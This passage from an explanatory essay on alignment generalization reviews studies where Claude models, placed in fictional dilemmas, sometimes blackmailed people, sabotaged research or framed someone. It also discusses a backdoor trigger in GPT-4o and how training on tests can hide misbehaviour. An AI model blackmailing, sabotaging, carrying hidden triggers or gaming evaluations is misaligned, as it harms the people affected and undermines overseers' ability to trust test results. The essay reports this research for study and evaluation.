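An alternative is to teach the model a lesson general enough to carry over by itself. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of doing this at Anthropic. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average.

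The researchers first trained the model on dilemmas much like the tests, using only transcripts in which it had behaved well. For a second dataset, they had the model write new answers that also discussed the ethics of the choice. In a third, users described their own ethical problems and the model, which faced no dilemma itself, gave them advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
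|---|---|---|
| None of these | | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the test-like dilemmas wasn't far more effective than the alternative, though it should have been if only the similarity of the situations mattered. The prediction gap may be part of the reason. A model that already behaves well in 78% of cases has little to learn from more transcripts in which it behaves well. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong may contain more that is new to the model, and it applies both to giving advice and to acting. Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure gradients, so this is only a guess.

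Training on the advice data also generalized further. On an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wide range of behaviour, the model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour. The test-like data did not reduce misalignment on held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Training directly on a test can therefore improve the result without much reducing the misbehaviour the test is meant to detect.

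The quality of the answers made most of the difference. The model had revised its advice to match Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that last revision, the same kind of data left misalignment at 19%, barely below the starting point. The results therefore aren't enough to conclude that advice generalises and demonstrations don't. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of good reasons from that of other improvements that came with the revision.

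Kutasov and colleagues cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on texts about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Training on documents can also affect what a model learns later. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents. In kernel terms, the earlier training may change which situations the network treats as alike, so the same later updates spread differently.

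OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model less aligned in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AIs scored similarly to models trained on documents about misaligned AIs. Anthropic, however, found that the benefits of its documents survived later reinforcement learning. Both findings could be right, since the models, documents and tests all differed, but it's too early to rely on document training to widen the spread.

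Even good behaviour can be tied to a context. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment from inside Anthropic, not an experimental result, but it came almost seven months after the advice results and suggests that the problem was still unsolved.

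### Testing how far good behaviour spreads

No method so far guarantees that a language model's good behaviour will reach new situations. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) offer a guarantee for the narrower task of checking whether it has. They describe what people want from a system as a large collection of requirements, each with its own test situations, a measure of failure between 0 and 1, and a limit on how much failure is acceptable. A self-driving car, for example, might have one requirement for stop signs and another for sudden hazards, so smooth driving on empty roads can't make up for hitting someone.

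To check a finished model, the tester draws requirements at random and tries the model on new examples of each. Suppose the tester wants to catch any model that exceeds its limit by more than 0.1 on more than 5% of requirements. With 120 requirements and 35 examples of each (4,200 in total), such a model has at most a 5% chance of passing every test, however it was trained.

The guarantee covers only the collection the tester draws from. If nobody thought to include questions in the format of a Python string, a model like Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o could pass. Even if 1% of the requirements contained the trigger, there would be a 30% chance that none of the 120 tests did. The tester also can't rely on the old results after repairing the model, because the guarantee requires a model that was finalized before the test.

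Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method that, like the minimax adversary, puts more weight on the requirements the model is failing. They prove that the method satisfies every training requirement if some model can meet them all by a margin and ordinary training finds a good enough model for each weighting. They leave open the question of when success on those requirements extends to new ones.
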